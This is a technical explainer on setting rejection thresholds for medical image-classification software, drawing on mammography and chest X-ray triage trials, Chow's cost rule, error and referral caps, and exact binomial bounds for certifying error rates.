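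OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a newer trial that did leave examinations unread in one of its two strategies. Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba, Spain, applied both strategies to the same 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without software. In the other, software cleared 19,917 low-risk examinations, and two radiologists read the remaining 11,384 with its help.

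| | Standard double reading | Software clears low-risk examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The software strategy found more cancers with about a third of the readings, but it also recalled more women. The relative increase of 14.8% was well beyond the 5% that the trial had set as acceptable. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reported that recall had met the target, which is wrong.)

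The two strategies together found 252 cancers, of which the software strategy missed 24. The software had cleared 11 of these, and radiologists had read the other 13 without recalling the women. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a page from the software's maker, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. The comparison should also count the 13 that radiologists missed, which makes it 24 to 54, still a large difference in the software's favour. The page also states that the product is not cleared in the US or certified in Europe for reading without a radiologist.

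Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard double reading or to screening in which software sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The trial is strong evidence for using software to decide how many people read a mammogram. It cannot show what happens when nobody reads one, because every examination went to at least one radiologist.

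### Readers who see only the hard cases

Every joint curve depends on an estimate of how well readers do on the referred images. If the clinic applied its readers' average error rate of 6.5% to those images, it would expect 42 errors in total at a referral rate of 40%, instead of the true 60.

Counting the readers' errors in each band corrects that mistake but may leave another. The readers made those errors while reading the usual mix of easy and hard photographs, and they may read the same photographs differently once the easy ones are gone. At a referral rate of 50%, the readers make 49 errors. If reading only the referred photographs raised that by 12%, to about 55, the joint system would make 65 errors, the same number as readers who see every photograph.

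This could make readers more or less accurate. Readers with half as many photographs can spend longer on each, but an unbroken run of difficult cases may tire them. A higher proportion of diseased cases may also make them more willing to diagnose disease, so they would find more cases but raise more false alarms.

The share of referred images that show disease depends on the rule for choosing them. When the clinic refers 30% of its photographs, 23% of the referred ones show disease, compared with 10% of all photographs. In Córdoba, the referred examinations contained about 21 known cancers per 1,000, compared with 8 per 1,000 overall. In Verboom's data, the uncertain examinations were harder and more often showed dense breast tissue, but they contained 8.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 9.8 in the certain ones. A finding about readers under one of these rules may not apply under another.

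The Córdoba figures allow a rough comparison on the same examinations. Of the 252 known cancers, 241 were in the referred group. Radiologists who read the full mix without software found 187 of those 241, or 78%. Radiologists who read only the referred examinations, with the software's help, found 228, or 95%. Radiologists can therefore read well when cancers are more common among the examinations they see, though the software's help could have hidden a loss from this concentration. The known cancers also exclude any that both strategies missed.

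In the German study, some radiologists created concentrated streams by accident. They read all the examinations tagged as normal in the software's viewer, then switched to their older viewer for the rest. Because they chose when to switch and the two viewers had different features, the study cannot separate the effect of the stream from the effect of the tools. Its calculation for leaving the tagged examinations unread uses the radiologists' actual decisions on the rest, so it assumes that removing the tagged examinations would not change those decisions.

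*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), a thesis from Radboud University, reports that radiologists performed better when they read mammograms in order from low to high breast density. A rule that removes the cases the model is confident about changes both the order and the mix of the images left for radiologists, but this result alone does not show whether they would read those images better or worse.

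Readers can also override a correct answer from the software. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, readers who settled disagreements overruled some of the software's recalls for women who later turned out to have cancer. In around half of these cases, the software had marked the correct place. A joint count treats these cases as errors even though the software was right, which is a reason to record what readers saw as well as what they decided.

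The best-controlled test would have the same readers read the same referred images twice, some weeks apart, once within the usual mix and once on their own, with no marks from the software either time. The joint curve could then include any difference in their errors. Verboom's group plans a prospective study of its strategy in 84,000 Dutch women, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). If radiologists in that study read only the uncertain examinations, it will measure how well they read when they see only those examinations, and how long the reading takes, which the retrospective study could not measure.

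## Setting a rejection rate before clinical use

The clinic's joint system made the fewest errors at a rejection rate of 50%, but that count treats the readers' time as free. Reading half of all photographs may cost more than the last few corrected errors are worth, or more than the clinic can staff. Before choosing a threshold, the clinic has to state what it wants from rejection. Franc and colleagues set out three ways to do this, which give the following answers for the ten bands:

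| Requirement | Number the clinic supplies | Aim of the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price errors and rejections | A rejection costs 0.12 of an error | Lowest total cost | Reject 30% |
| Cap the error rate | At most 5% errors in the accepted set | Most photographs accepted | Reject 30% |
| Cap the rejection rate | Readers can take 150 of 1,000 | Lowest error rate in the accepted set | Reject 10%, which leaves 7.3% errors |

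In 1970, Chow formulated the version that assigns a penalty to each rejection. Pietraszek proposed the limit on errors in 2005, and Franc and colleagues added the limit on rejections, for which they knew of no earlier formal definition. They proved that in all three cases the best strategy is to choose the answer with the lowest expected loss and reject the input if that loss is above a threshold. A clinic that changes its requirement can therefore change the threshold without retraining the model. Some methods, however, build the rejection penalty into training, so changing the penalty means retraining.

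### What a rejection costs

Suppose an error costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs λ. If the model has a probability p of being wrong about a photograph, accepting its answer costs p on average, and rejecting it costs λ. Rejecting is cheaper whenever

p > λ

This is Chow's rule. Choosing the lower-cost option for each photograph gives the lowest total cost, because the total is the sum over all photographs. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) applies the same rule to outlines of structures in scans, with λ as the cost of a review. This cost is ρ in Condessa and colleagues' measure.

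At λ = 0.12, the clinic should reject the bands in which the model is wrong on 34%, 24% and 16% of photographs, and keep the band with 10%. Adding up the costs gives the same answer:

| Rejection rate | Errors accepted | Cost of rejections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 66 | 12 | 78 |
| 20% | 42 | 24 | 66 |
| 30% | 26 | 36 | 62 |
| 40% | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| 50% | 10 | 60 | 70 |

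The weight given to a referral, relative to an error, doesn't have to be exact. Of these rates, 30% is the best for any weight between 0.10 and 0.16, so colleagues who disagree about whether a referral is as bad as 0.11 or 0.15 of an error would still choose the same rate. At a weight of 0.20 the best rate would be 20%, and at 0.08 it would be 40%.

With two classes, Chow's rule at λ = 0.12 rejects every photograph whose largest class probability is below 0.88. Applying this threshold to a network's outputs works only if they are calibrated. An overconfident network might give 0.95 to photographs that it gets wrong 16% of the time, and the clinic would then accept them even though their error rate is above 12%. It is safer to base the threshold on error rates counted on labelled photographs within each band of predicted probability.

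A single cost per referral also obscures the readers' mistakes. If a reading costs c and the reader is wrong with probability h, a referral costs c + h, and the clinic should refer when the model's error probability p exceeds c + h. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even points from the same two quantities. In the four least confident bands, the clinic's readers make 16, 12, 8 and 4 fewer errors than the model. If a reading costs 0.05 times as much as an error, the 100 readings in a band cost as much as 5 errors, so referral is worthwhile in the first three bands but not the fourth, and the best rate is again 30%.

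### Capping errors or referrals

At a rejection rate of 20%, the clinic's model makes 42 errors on the 800 photographs it accepts, an error rate of 5.25%, which is above a 5% cap. Rejecting the whole next band as well would lower the error rate to 3.7%. If the clinic instead set the threshold inside that band, and errors were spread evenly through it, a rejection rate of about 22% would be enough to meet the cap.

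The 5% cap applies to the average error rate over accepted photographs, so individual photographs can carry a higher risk. The last photographs rejected under the cap come from a band with a 16% error rate. To keep every accepted band below 5%, the clinic would have to reject half of all photographs. In Franc and colleagues' result, too, the limit for an individual input is never lower than the target for the average, and it is usually higher. A clinic that promises "no more than 5% errors" should specify whether that limit applies to the average or to individual photographs.

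No threshold at a band edge can meet a cap of 1%, because the clinic's error rate is at least 1.7% at all ten rejection rates. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of models that read brain scans and state their own confidence, records the largest share of answers that any threshold can accept while meeting a cap, or 0 if no threshold can meet it. According to the study, even a positive share does not guarantee that the threshold will meet the cap on new data, because the threshold was chosen after seeing the outcomes.

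If the readers can review only 150 photographs, rejecting one full band leaves 66 errors among 900, or 7.3%. The clinic could use the remaining capacity of 50 by rejecting half of the next band, which would leave about 54 errors among 850, or 6.4%. If every photograph in that band had the same score, the optimal rule would pick the half at random. Patients may reasonably object to random selection, so a second criterion, such as image quality, would be a better tiebreaker.

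A cap also implies how bad a referral is relative to an error. With 150 places, the last photographs rejected have an error rate of 24%, so the clinic is acting as though a referral were about 0.24 times as bad as an error. Under the 5% cap, the implied ratio is about 0.16.

### When there are too few readers to meet the cap

The clinic needs about 220 readings per 1,000 photographs to keep errors at 5%, and it has 150. It can respond in several ways:

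- Pay for about 70 more readings. They would remove about 15 errors, or one for every five readings, which is a concrete case to put to a manager.
- Photograph fewer people in the same period. At a rejection rate of 22%, 150 readings are enough for about 680 photographs.
- Use a model that ranks errors better. The clinic's first model left only 24 errors at a rejection rate of 20%. With 150 rejections it would leave about 43 or fewer, provided its error rate falls as confidence rises, and that is close to the cap.
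- Retake blurred photographs on the spot, so that fewer reach a reader.

The clinic should not lower the threshold on busy days, because a patient's risk of an uncorrected error would then depend on the day of the appointment. A shortage of readers is not evidence that a higher error rate is safe.

If none of these remedies is available, the people responsible for patient safety can openly raise the cap or decide against using the model. The choice depends on what would happen without the model. A clinic that cannot read 220 photographs cannot read 1,000, and if patients would otherwise wait many months, a 6.4% error rate may be the lesser harm. That error rate would be much harder to justify if another clinic could read all the photographs promptly.

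### Separate numbers for missed disease and false alarms

So far every error has had the same price. Suppose instead that a missed case of retinopathy costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and a referral costs 0.12. For a photograph with a probability q of showing disease, the expected costs are:

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Report no disease | 10 × q |
| Report disease | 1 × (1 − q) |
| Refer | 0.12 |

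Referral has the lowest expected loss when q, the probability of disease, is between 0.012 and 0.88. If both errors had a penalty of 1, the range would be 0.12 to 0.88. Suppose a photograph has a 5% chance of disease, so the model is 95% confident that the eye is healthy. With equal penalties, the clinic would accept that answer. With a penalty of 10 for a missed case, accepting it has an expected loss of 0.5, about four times that of a referral. The clinic therefore needs a stricter confidence threshold for "no disease" than for "disease", instead of a single threshold for both.

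*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) recounts that in 1975 Pauker and Kassirer derived the best threshold for treating a patient, given the probability of disease and the patient's own valuation of the outcomes. The paper finds that thresholds in practice generally have no such basis. For example, guidelines on preventive treatment for healthy women at risk of breast cancer use a threshold of 0.017, and the paper found no explanation for it in the documentation.

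Caps on errors need the same separation. At a rejection rate of 30%, the clinic meets its 5% cap on errors, but the model wrongly clears 12 of the 100 patients with retinopathy. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), a review, includes a study in which software cleared 1,010,825 of 1,012,851 X-rays. Only 1,011 of the cleared X-rays (0.1%) were abnormal, which would satisfy almost any cap on the overall error rate, but they made up a third of all the abnormal X-rays.

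Developers of screening software therefore often cap missed disease directly. RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography* describes a system whose developers used validation data to find the threshold that gave 99% sensitivity, with 97% as an alternative. But capping missed disease does not limit false alarms, which also do harm. According to *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography*, more than half of people who have ten screening mammograms will get at least one false-positive callback, and more than a fifth will have an unnecessary biopsy. A rule that Hanczar and Dougherty proposed in 2008 limits both by accepting as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate of each class below its own limit. Franc and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of the error cap.

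### Who can supply the numbers

Patients and the doctors who treat them are best placed to judge how the harm of a missed case compares with that of a false alarm. The comparison depends on the disease and on what happens to the patient next. Missing mild retinopathy may matter little if the patient returns for another photograph in a year, but missing a treatable condition that threatens sight may lead to permanent vision loss.

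The department's manager can say how much reading capacity the department has and what a reading costs. Capacity is better stated in hours than in images, because rejected images tend to take longer to read. In the German screening programme, for example, examinations without the "normal" tag took longer to read than those with it.

Whoever is responsible for patient safety must agree to any cap on errors. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) propose that software that reports X-rays on its own should at least meet the Royal College of Radiologists' standards for human reporters. They want radiologists, radiographers, regulators, manufacturers, patients and referring doctors to agree on the details. UK law currently requires a human operator to sign every report, so software cannot yet report on its own there.

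The model's developer can supply the error counts for each threshold, but it should not decide how to weigh errors against rejections or where to set the cap, because a low rejection rate makes the product easier to sell.

### A quality standard for tumour outlines

Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero (2026), in *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications*, turn two numbers from clinicians into a threshold for outlines of tumours. The quality standard Q is the lowest acceptable Dice score, and the risk tolerance R limits how often the system may accept an outline below that standard. Their procedure has three steps:

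1. List the certainty scores of all outlines with a Dice score below Q. These are the candidate thresholds.
2. For each candidate, count the substandard outlines that the system would accept, and choose the most permissive candidate that keeps their share within R.
3. Count the accepted outlines that meet the standard. Their share of all scans is the automation gain. Repeat the count on bootstrap samples to find a lower limit for it.

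In the example with abdominal CT scans, Q is 0.7 and R is 5%. With 95% confidence, at least 27% of scans get an acceptable outline without review, and up to 68% go to an expert.

Rimez and colleagues describe the result as fewer than 5% substandard outlines among the automated ones, but their formula divides by all scans, including those sent for review, which gives the generalised risk. If accepted scans with good outlines make up 27% of all scans and accepted scans with poor outlines make up 5%, then 5 / 32, or about 16%, of the accepted outlines are poor. This share is the selective risk, and a clinician who asks for 5% most likely means 5% of the outlines that nobody checks.

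The approach still shows differences that can't be seen in an average Dice score. With R at 3% and Q at 0.7, the gain was more than 50% on brain MRI, the best-performing dataset. On pancreas scans, the guaranteed gain was no larger than the risk for most systems. Raising Q to 0.8 reduced the gain on brain scans to 40% or less. The ranking of the uncertainty methods also changed with Q and R, so a hospital should fix both numbers before it compares products.

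### Clearing mammograms without a radiologist

A rule-out system may clear patients but never diagnoses disease, so everyone it does not clear goes to a reader. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated one on 114,229 screening mammograms from a single institution, of which 864 preceded a cancer diagnosis within 12 months. Mirai, a free deep-learning model, gave each examination a risk score, and the researchers compared two thresholds:

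| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations cleared by the software | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Examinations still read | 73,102 (64%) | 29,009 (25%) |
| Cancers among those cleared | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers that radiologists had found | 30 | 141 |
| Healthy women spared a recall | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Cancers still in the reading pile that radiologists had missed | 129 | 66 |

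Bernstein and colleagues call 0.20 mathematically optimal because it maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Each missed cancer lowers J by 1/864 and each unnecessary reading lowers it by 1/113,365, so a missed cancer counts as much as 131 unnecessary readings. This ratio depends only on how rare cancer is. In a population with twice as much cancer, a missed cancer would count about half as much, although it would harm the patient just as much.

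The threshold of 0.05 comes from a requirement that a clinic might actually state: no overall increase in missed cancers. The software would clear 30 cancers that radiologists had found. To make up for them, radiologists would have to find 30 of the 129 cancers they had previously missed, or 23%, perhaps because they have fewer examinations to read. Bernstein and colleagues assumed 30% for illustration and stress that the true figure is unknown. The permissible rate depends heavily on this assumption:

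| Share of previously missed cancers that radiologists now find | Most examinations the software can clear without a net loss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 70% | 53% |

If radiologists did not improve at all, clearing even 10% of examinations would lead to two more missed cancers. At a threshold of 0.20, even finding all 66 previously missed cancers would leave 75 more missed than before. A hospital would therefore have to test "no additional missed cancers at 36%" with its own readers.

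The table also shows the trade-off between thresholds. Moving the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 avoids 44,093 readings and 3,359 recalls of healthy women, but misses another 111 cancers that radiologists had found. That is about 400 readings and 30 recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed.

In *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) propose putting such outcomes on one scale by giving each a value. Bernstein and colleagues object that these values are hard to define and justify. That is true, but every threshold implies a value for a missed cancer, including a threshold chosen with Youden's J, and people can challenge that value only if it is stated.

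When a San Francisco public hospital first used Mirai, the team chose the threshold to fit the clinic's capacity instead. The hospital used the model to offer high-risk women a same-day reading and further tests, and radiologists still interpreted the mammograms. MedImaging's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup* reports that the team used more than 114,000 archived mammograms to find thresholds that would catch enough high-risk cases without overwhelming the service. The team planned to flag the 10% of examinations with the highest risk. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* reports that the model flagged 525 of 4,145 examinations (12.7%), about 110 more than planned. A clinic with a capacity cap should therefore leave some places free.

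### Ruling out disease on chest X-rays

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, asked how many chest X-rays software could report as unremarkable without adding diagnostic errors. They used X-rays from 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals, and 37.2% of the X-rays were unremarkable. The sensitivities and specificities below come from HealthDay, and the approximate counts are calculated from them.

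| Sensitivity | Specificity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared | Share of all X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 179 | 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 344 | 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 385 | 25 | 21% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 15 more unremarkable X-rays for each additional abnormal X-ray cleared. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only about three more for each additional abnormal one. A hospital that looked only at the share of X-rays cleared would miss how much worse the second reduction is.

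A cap on critical misses leads to a different threshold from a cap on all misses. When the researchers set the software to the radiologists' sensitivity of 87.2%, both missed the same share of abnormal X-rays, but the software made critical misses on 2.2% of abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists. The software's rate of critical misses fell to the radiologists' level at a sensitivity of 95.4%. In HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*, Plesner suggests that radiologists use the clinical background, which the software does not, and concludes that the software has to be more sensitive than they are. RSNA quotes Plesner as saying that more than 20% of all X-rays could have gone without a radiologist's report, though a prospective test should come first.

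Storey, Chung and colleagues have since run a larger prospective test, described in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (2026). For a year, a commercial product analysed 63,083 X-rays at five UK hospital sites in a silent trial, in which its results did not affect care. It labelled 12,422 of them (20%) normal, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 35%. Experts found 31 clinically significant misses. The study reports these as 0.05% of all X-rays, but the relevant rate for a patient whose X-ray goes unread is 0.25% of those labelled normal, or one in 400.

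The similar shares in Denmark and the UK do not make 20% a standard. In Vasilev and colleagues' review of 11 studies, the share of X-rays cleared ranges from 15.0% to 99.8%. The lower limit is too high, because the review lists an earlier Danish study's specificity, 28.0%, as the share cleared, while the counts in the same table give 8.5%. Much of the variation comes from differences between patients, since software can clear far more X-rays in a healthy population than in a hospital. Nash and colleagues add that studies define "normal" differently, and that a stricter definition leaves fewer X-rays to clear. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use, but only two of the 11 studies were prospective, so a hospital still needs to derive a rate from its own patients and definition of "normal".

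### Two shortcuts

Some researchers choose the threshold with a formula. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* sets a separate entropy threshold for each of four conditions. The method collects the entropy of the model's correct predictions, tries thresholds between the 75th and 95th percentiles of those values, and keeps the one with the best AUC among accepted X-rays, with rejections limited to 25% by default. On test data from three sources, the rejection rate ranged from 0.88% to 45.73% and exceeded 25% in 6 of the 12 combinations of condition and source. AUC fell in 4 of the 12.

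Setting the threshold at a percentile of the right answers fixes the share of right answers that the model rejects on the calibration data, but not the total rejection rate or the error rate. For the clinic's model, a threshold that rejects 25% of right answers also rejects 74% of wrong ones, so it rejects 30% of all answers. That total would be higher on a harder set of photographs.

The thresholds can also imply odd trade-offs between referrals and errors. In four of the 12 combinations, the entropy threshold was 0.69, just below the maximum of 0.693 for a yes-or-no question. That threshold rejects only images with predicted probabilities between about 0.46 and 0.54. If the probabilities are calibrated, Chow's rule would give that threshold only if a referral were nearly half as bad as an error, which is hard to defend for a chest X-ray. A quantile taken over all calibration images, whether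 the model classified them correctly or not, is a good way to apply a cap on referrals, but the cap itself still has to be chosen.

Valeriano, Kohan Marzagão and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare*, choose the threshold that minimises a weighted score:

score = 4 × (1 − F1) + rejection rate + (1 − mean confidence)

F1 here is the average over the two classes. The researchers call the weights of 4, 1 and 1 a reasonable starting point that users can adjust. They tested the method on health records and text, not images, and combined it with a filter that removes difficult cases from the training data. The same weights led to very different acceptance rates. For requests to see a specialist, one combination of filter and confidence score accepted about 92% of cases, and another accepted between 1% and 2%. For patients with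 dengue, the weights led to no rejections when the researchers used an uncertainty measure from several models.

Using the score would also lead the clinic to reject no photographs rather than 30%, even though rejecting 30% removes 74 of the 100 errors. The average F1 barely changes at that rate, from 0.779 to 0.781, because most of the diseased photographs are rejected. The F1 term therefore improves by less than 0.01, while the rejection term worsens by 0.30. Mean confidence would have to rise by more than 0.29 to compensate, which is impossible if it starts near 0.9, as it would for a calibrated model with 90% accuracy.

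Rewarding confidence is also a mistake in itself, since a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate, which doesn't help patients. Valeriano and colleagues are right that a clinic has to balance performance against rejections. It could do this directly by counting missed disease, false alarms and referrals, then adding the counts together using an agreed weight for each. The score would then be Chow's total cost.

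## Testing the chosen threshold on limited data

In the clinic's ten bands, a rejection rate of about 22% leaves 39 errors among 780 accepted photographs, exactly the 5% the clinic allows. With the same threshold, the error rate on new patients may well exceed 5%. Even if the clinic had picked the threshold without looking at the results, the true error rate would be about as likely to be above 5% as below it. Picking the threshold because it did well on these photographs makes a true rate above 5% more likely, just as the highest point of a noisy curve tends to be too high.

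Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect for a questionnaire in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled data from 44,503 people, treated them as a complete population and drew 1,000 simulated studies of each sample size from it. In each study they chose the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. On average, studies of 100 people overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points, and studies of 1,000 people by 1.8. The average error in specificity stayed within one point, probably because specificity is estimated from people without major depression, who made up about 90% of the total. The chosen cutoff was also unstable. In similar work on another depression questionnaire, it ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100, and from 8 to 13 in samples of 1,000.

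### Separate data for each decision

Training the model, choosing the threshold and testing the result each require different cases. A network has already fitted its training images, so it makes few errors on them and assigns them high confidence. A threshold chosen on those images would accept too many new ones. The clinic should choose the threshold on a separate calibration set, then run the model with that threshold once on a test set. If the clinic adjusts the threshold after seeing the test result, it has used the test set for calibration and needs new cases for a fair test.

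Any other part that learns from data needs its own cases as well. *ShiftGuard*, whose images are small everyday pictures in ten classes, kept six sets apart:

| Set | Images | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 45,000 | The network's weights |
| Selection | 2,000 | Which stage of training to keep |
| Reference | 1,000 | The typical features of each class, for the distance score |
| Fitting | 1,000 | How to combine the scores, and which thresholds to consider |
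| Calibration | 1,000 | Which of those thresholds to use |
| Test | 10,000 | Nothing |

### A threshold from "repeated experiments"

Hao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI*, had 2,303 MRI slices from 410 patients. Their network made 50 predictions for each slice with dropout, and they turned the variance D of those predictions into a confidence score:

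C = 1 − D / 0.25

The largest possible variance is 0.25, so C runs from 0 to 1. The system rejected slices with a score below 0.8. It accepted 1,861 slices (80.8%) and got 101 of them wrong. Its accuracy was 94.6% on the accepted slices, compared with 79.3% on all slices.

Hao and colleagues call the threshold predefined in their methods, but in their results they write that they settled on 0.8 after "repeated experiments", without saying which slices those experiments used. They had no separate test cohort. They divided the patients into five folds and pooled the predictions for the held-out folds. If they compared thresholds on those pooled predictions, they measured the 94.6% on the same slices they used to choose the threshold. The inflation may be small with so many slices, but readers can't check because the paper gives no results for any other threshold.

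The model was wrong on 377 of the 442 rejected slices, or 85%, though a two-class model that is unsure should still be right about half the time. Reversing its answer on every rejected slice would raise accuracy on the full set from 79.3% to 92.8%. This pattern needs an explanation before anyone relies on the threshold. Hao and colleagues also report that the model was more accurate than a senior radiologist, by 94.6% to 90.8%, but the radiologist's figure covers all 2,303 slices, including those the model rejected.

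### An upper bound on the error rate

The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, shows how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If the model makes k errors on m accepted images, the upper bound is the value U that solves

Σ from j = 0 to k of C(m, j) × U^j × (1 − U)^(m − j) = δ

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of m. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were U. With δ = 0.05, a true rate above U would produce k or fewer errors less than 5% of the time. Most statistical software can compute U, which is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k.

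Suppose the clinic's 1,000 photographs are its calibration set:

| Rejection rate | Errors / accepted | Observed error rate | 95% bound, one threshold | 95% bound, corrected for nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 / 900 | 7.3% | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 42 / 800 | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| 30% | 26 / 700 | 3.7% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| 40% | 16 / 600 | 2.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 10 / 500 | 2.0% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
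| 60% | 7 / 400 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 70% | 5 / 300 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 80% | 4 / 200 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| 90% | 3 / 100 | 3.0% | 7.6% | 10.4% |

At a rejection rate of 30%, the observed error rate is well under the cap, but the bound is 5.1%, just over it. At 40%, the bound falls to 4.0% and the threshold passes, but the clinic must read another 100 photographs per 1,000. The bound rises again at the highest rejection rates because few accepted photographs remain from which to estimate the error rate.

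A threshold can be safe and still fail the test. If the true error rate at 30% rejection is 3.7%, the clinic is within its cap but has too few photographs to show it. For an 80% chance of passing, it would need roughly 1,700 accepted photographs, or about 2,400 including the rejected ones.

The next table gives the number of accepted cases needed to certify an error rate with 95% confidence, for a single threshold fixed in advance:

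| Errors seen | To certify 5% | To certify 2% | To certify 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 3 | 153 | 386 | 773 |
| 5 | 208 | 523 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 336 | 845 | 1,693 |

The values in the top row are close to 3 divided by the target rate. The counts include only accepted cases, so a clinic that rejects 40% needs 1,749 labelled photographs to obtain 1,049 accepted ones.

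The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. For the prostate slices, 101 errors in 1,861 would give a bound of 6.4%, but each patient contributed between five and six slices on average. In the extreme case where the model gets either all or none of a patient's slices right, the 1,861 slices are equivalent to only about 330 independent ones, and the bound is about 8%. The correct bound lies between these two values, and resampling whole patients would give an estimate of it.

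### Correcting for the choice of threshold

A 95% bound can fail 5% of the time. If the clinic calculates a bound for each of nine thresholds and picks the threshold it likes best, the chance that at least one bound fails could be as high as 45%. Sesia and Svetnik (2025) point out in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* that the real figure is lower, because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same patients. Uncorrected bounds still did not reliably reach the stated confidence level in their experiments.

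The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of candidates. With nine candidates, each bound uses 0.05 / 9 ≈ 0.0056, and all nine bounds hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence. The clinic's bound at 40% rejection rises from 4.0% to 4.8%, which still passes, but one more error would have pushed it over the 5% limit.

The clinic could avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one part of the data and calculating a single bound on the rest. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes this approach for a system that checks mathematical reasoning. If each part had 500 photographs, a 40% rejection rate would leave 300 accepted photographs in the second part, with about 8 errors. That gives a bound of 4.8%, the same as correcting for nine thresholds on all 1,000 photographs. Splitting the data is better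 when there are many candidate thresholds. With 315 of them, the corrected bound for 16 errors in 600 accepted photographs would be 5.9%.

Some researchers skip both steps. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) tries every distinct calibration score as a threshold with uncorrected bounds. The paper states that the result has no guarantee and relies on separate test data. This is reasonable if the test set is large enough to evaluate the chosen threshold reliably.

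### Searching with few tests

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use binary search to reduce the number of tests. Their procedure sorts the calibration images by confidence and starts with the middle threshold. If the bound is below the cap, it next tries a threshold that accepts more images; otherwise, it tries one that accepts fewer. With n images, the search takes at most log₂ n steps, rounded up, so the procedure divides δ by that number. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses the same procedure to decide which molecules a model has identified reliably.

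For the clinic's 1,000 photographs, the search takes ten steps, each with δ = 0.005. The threshold at 50% rejection passes with a bound of 4.2%. At 25% rejection, the model makes about 34 errors on the 750 accepted photographs, and the threshold fails with a bound of 6.9%. The search then converges to a rejection rate near 40%. It returns the last threshold it tried and the bound for that threshold, so the clinic should check that this bound is below the cap.

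The method is meant to guarantee that the true error rate exceeds the returned bound with probability less than δ, provided that the calibration images are independent draws from the same population as future ones. However, the published proof has a gap because it treats each threshold as fixed beforehand, while the search uses the labels to choose which threshold to try next. A clinic can close the gap by listing a few candidate thresholds in advance and correcting the bound for testing all of them.

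Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on everyday pictures with target error rates between 1% and 25%. In 23 of 38 results, the error rate was higher on the test images than on the calibration images, which is why a margin is necessary. The test error rate never exceeded the target. But the published bounds are tighter than those their formula gives. For the 1% target on one collection, the model made about 31 errors on some 3,900 accepted calibration images. At the stated 99.9% confidence, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the reported 0.99%. The thresholds worked well on these images, but the results don't show that they carried a 99.9% guarantee.

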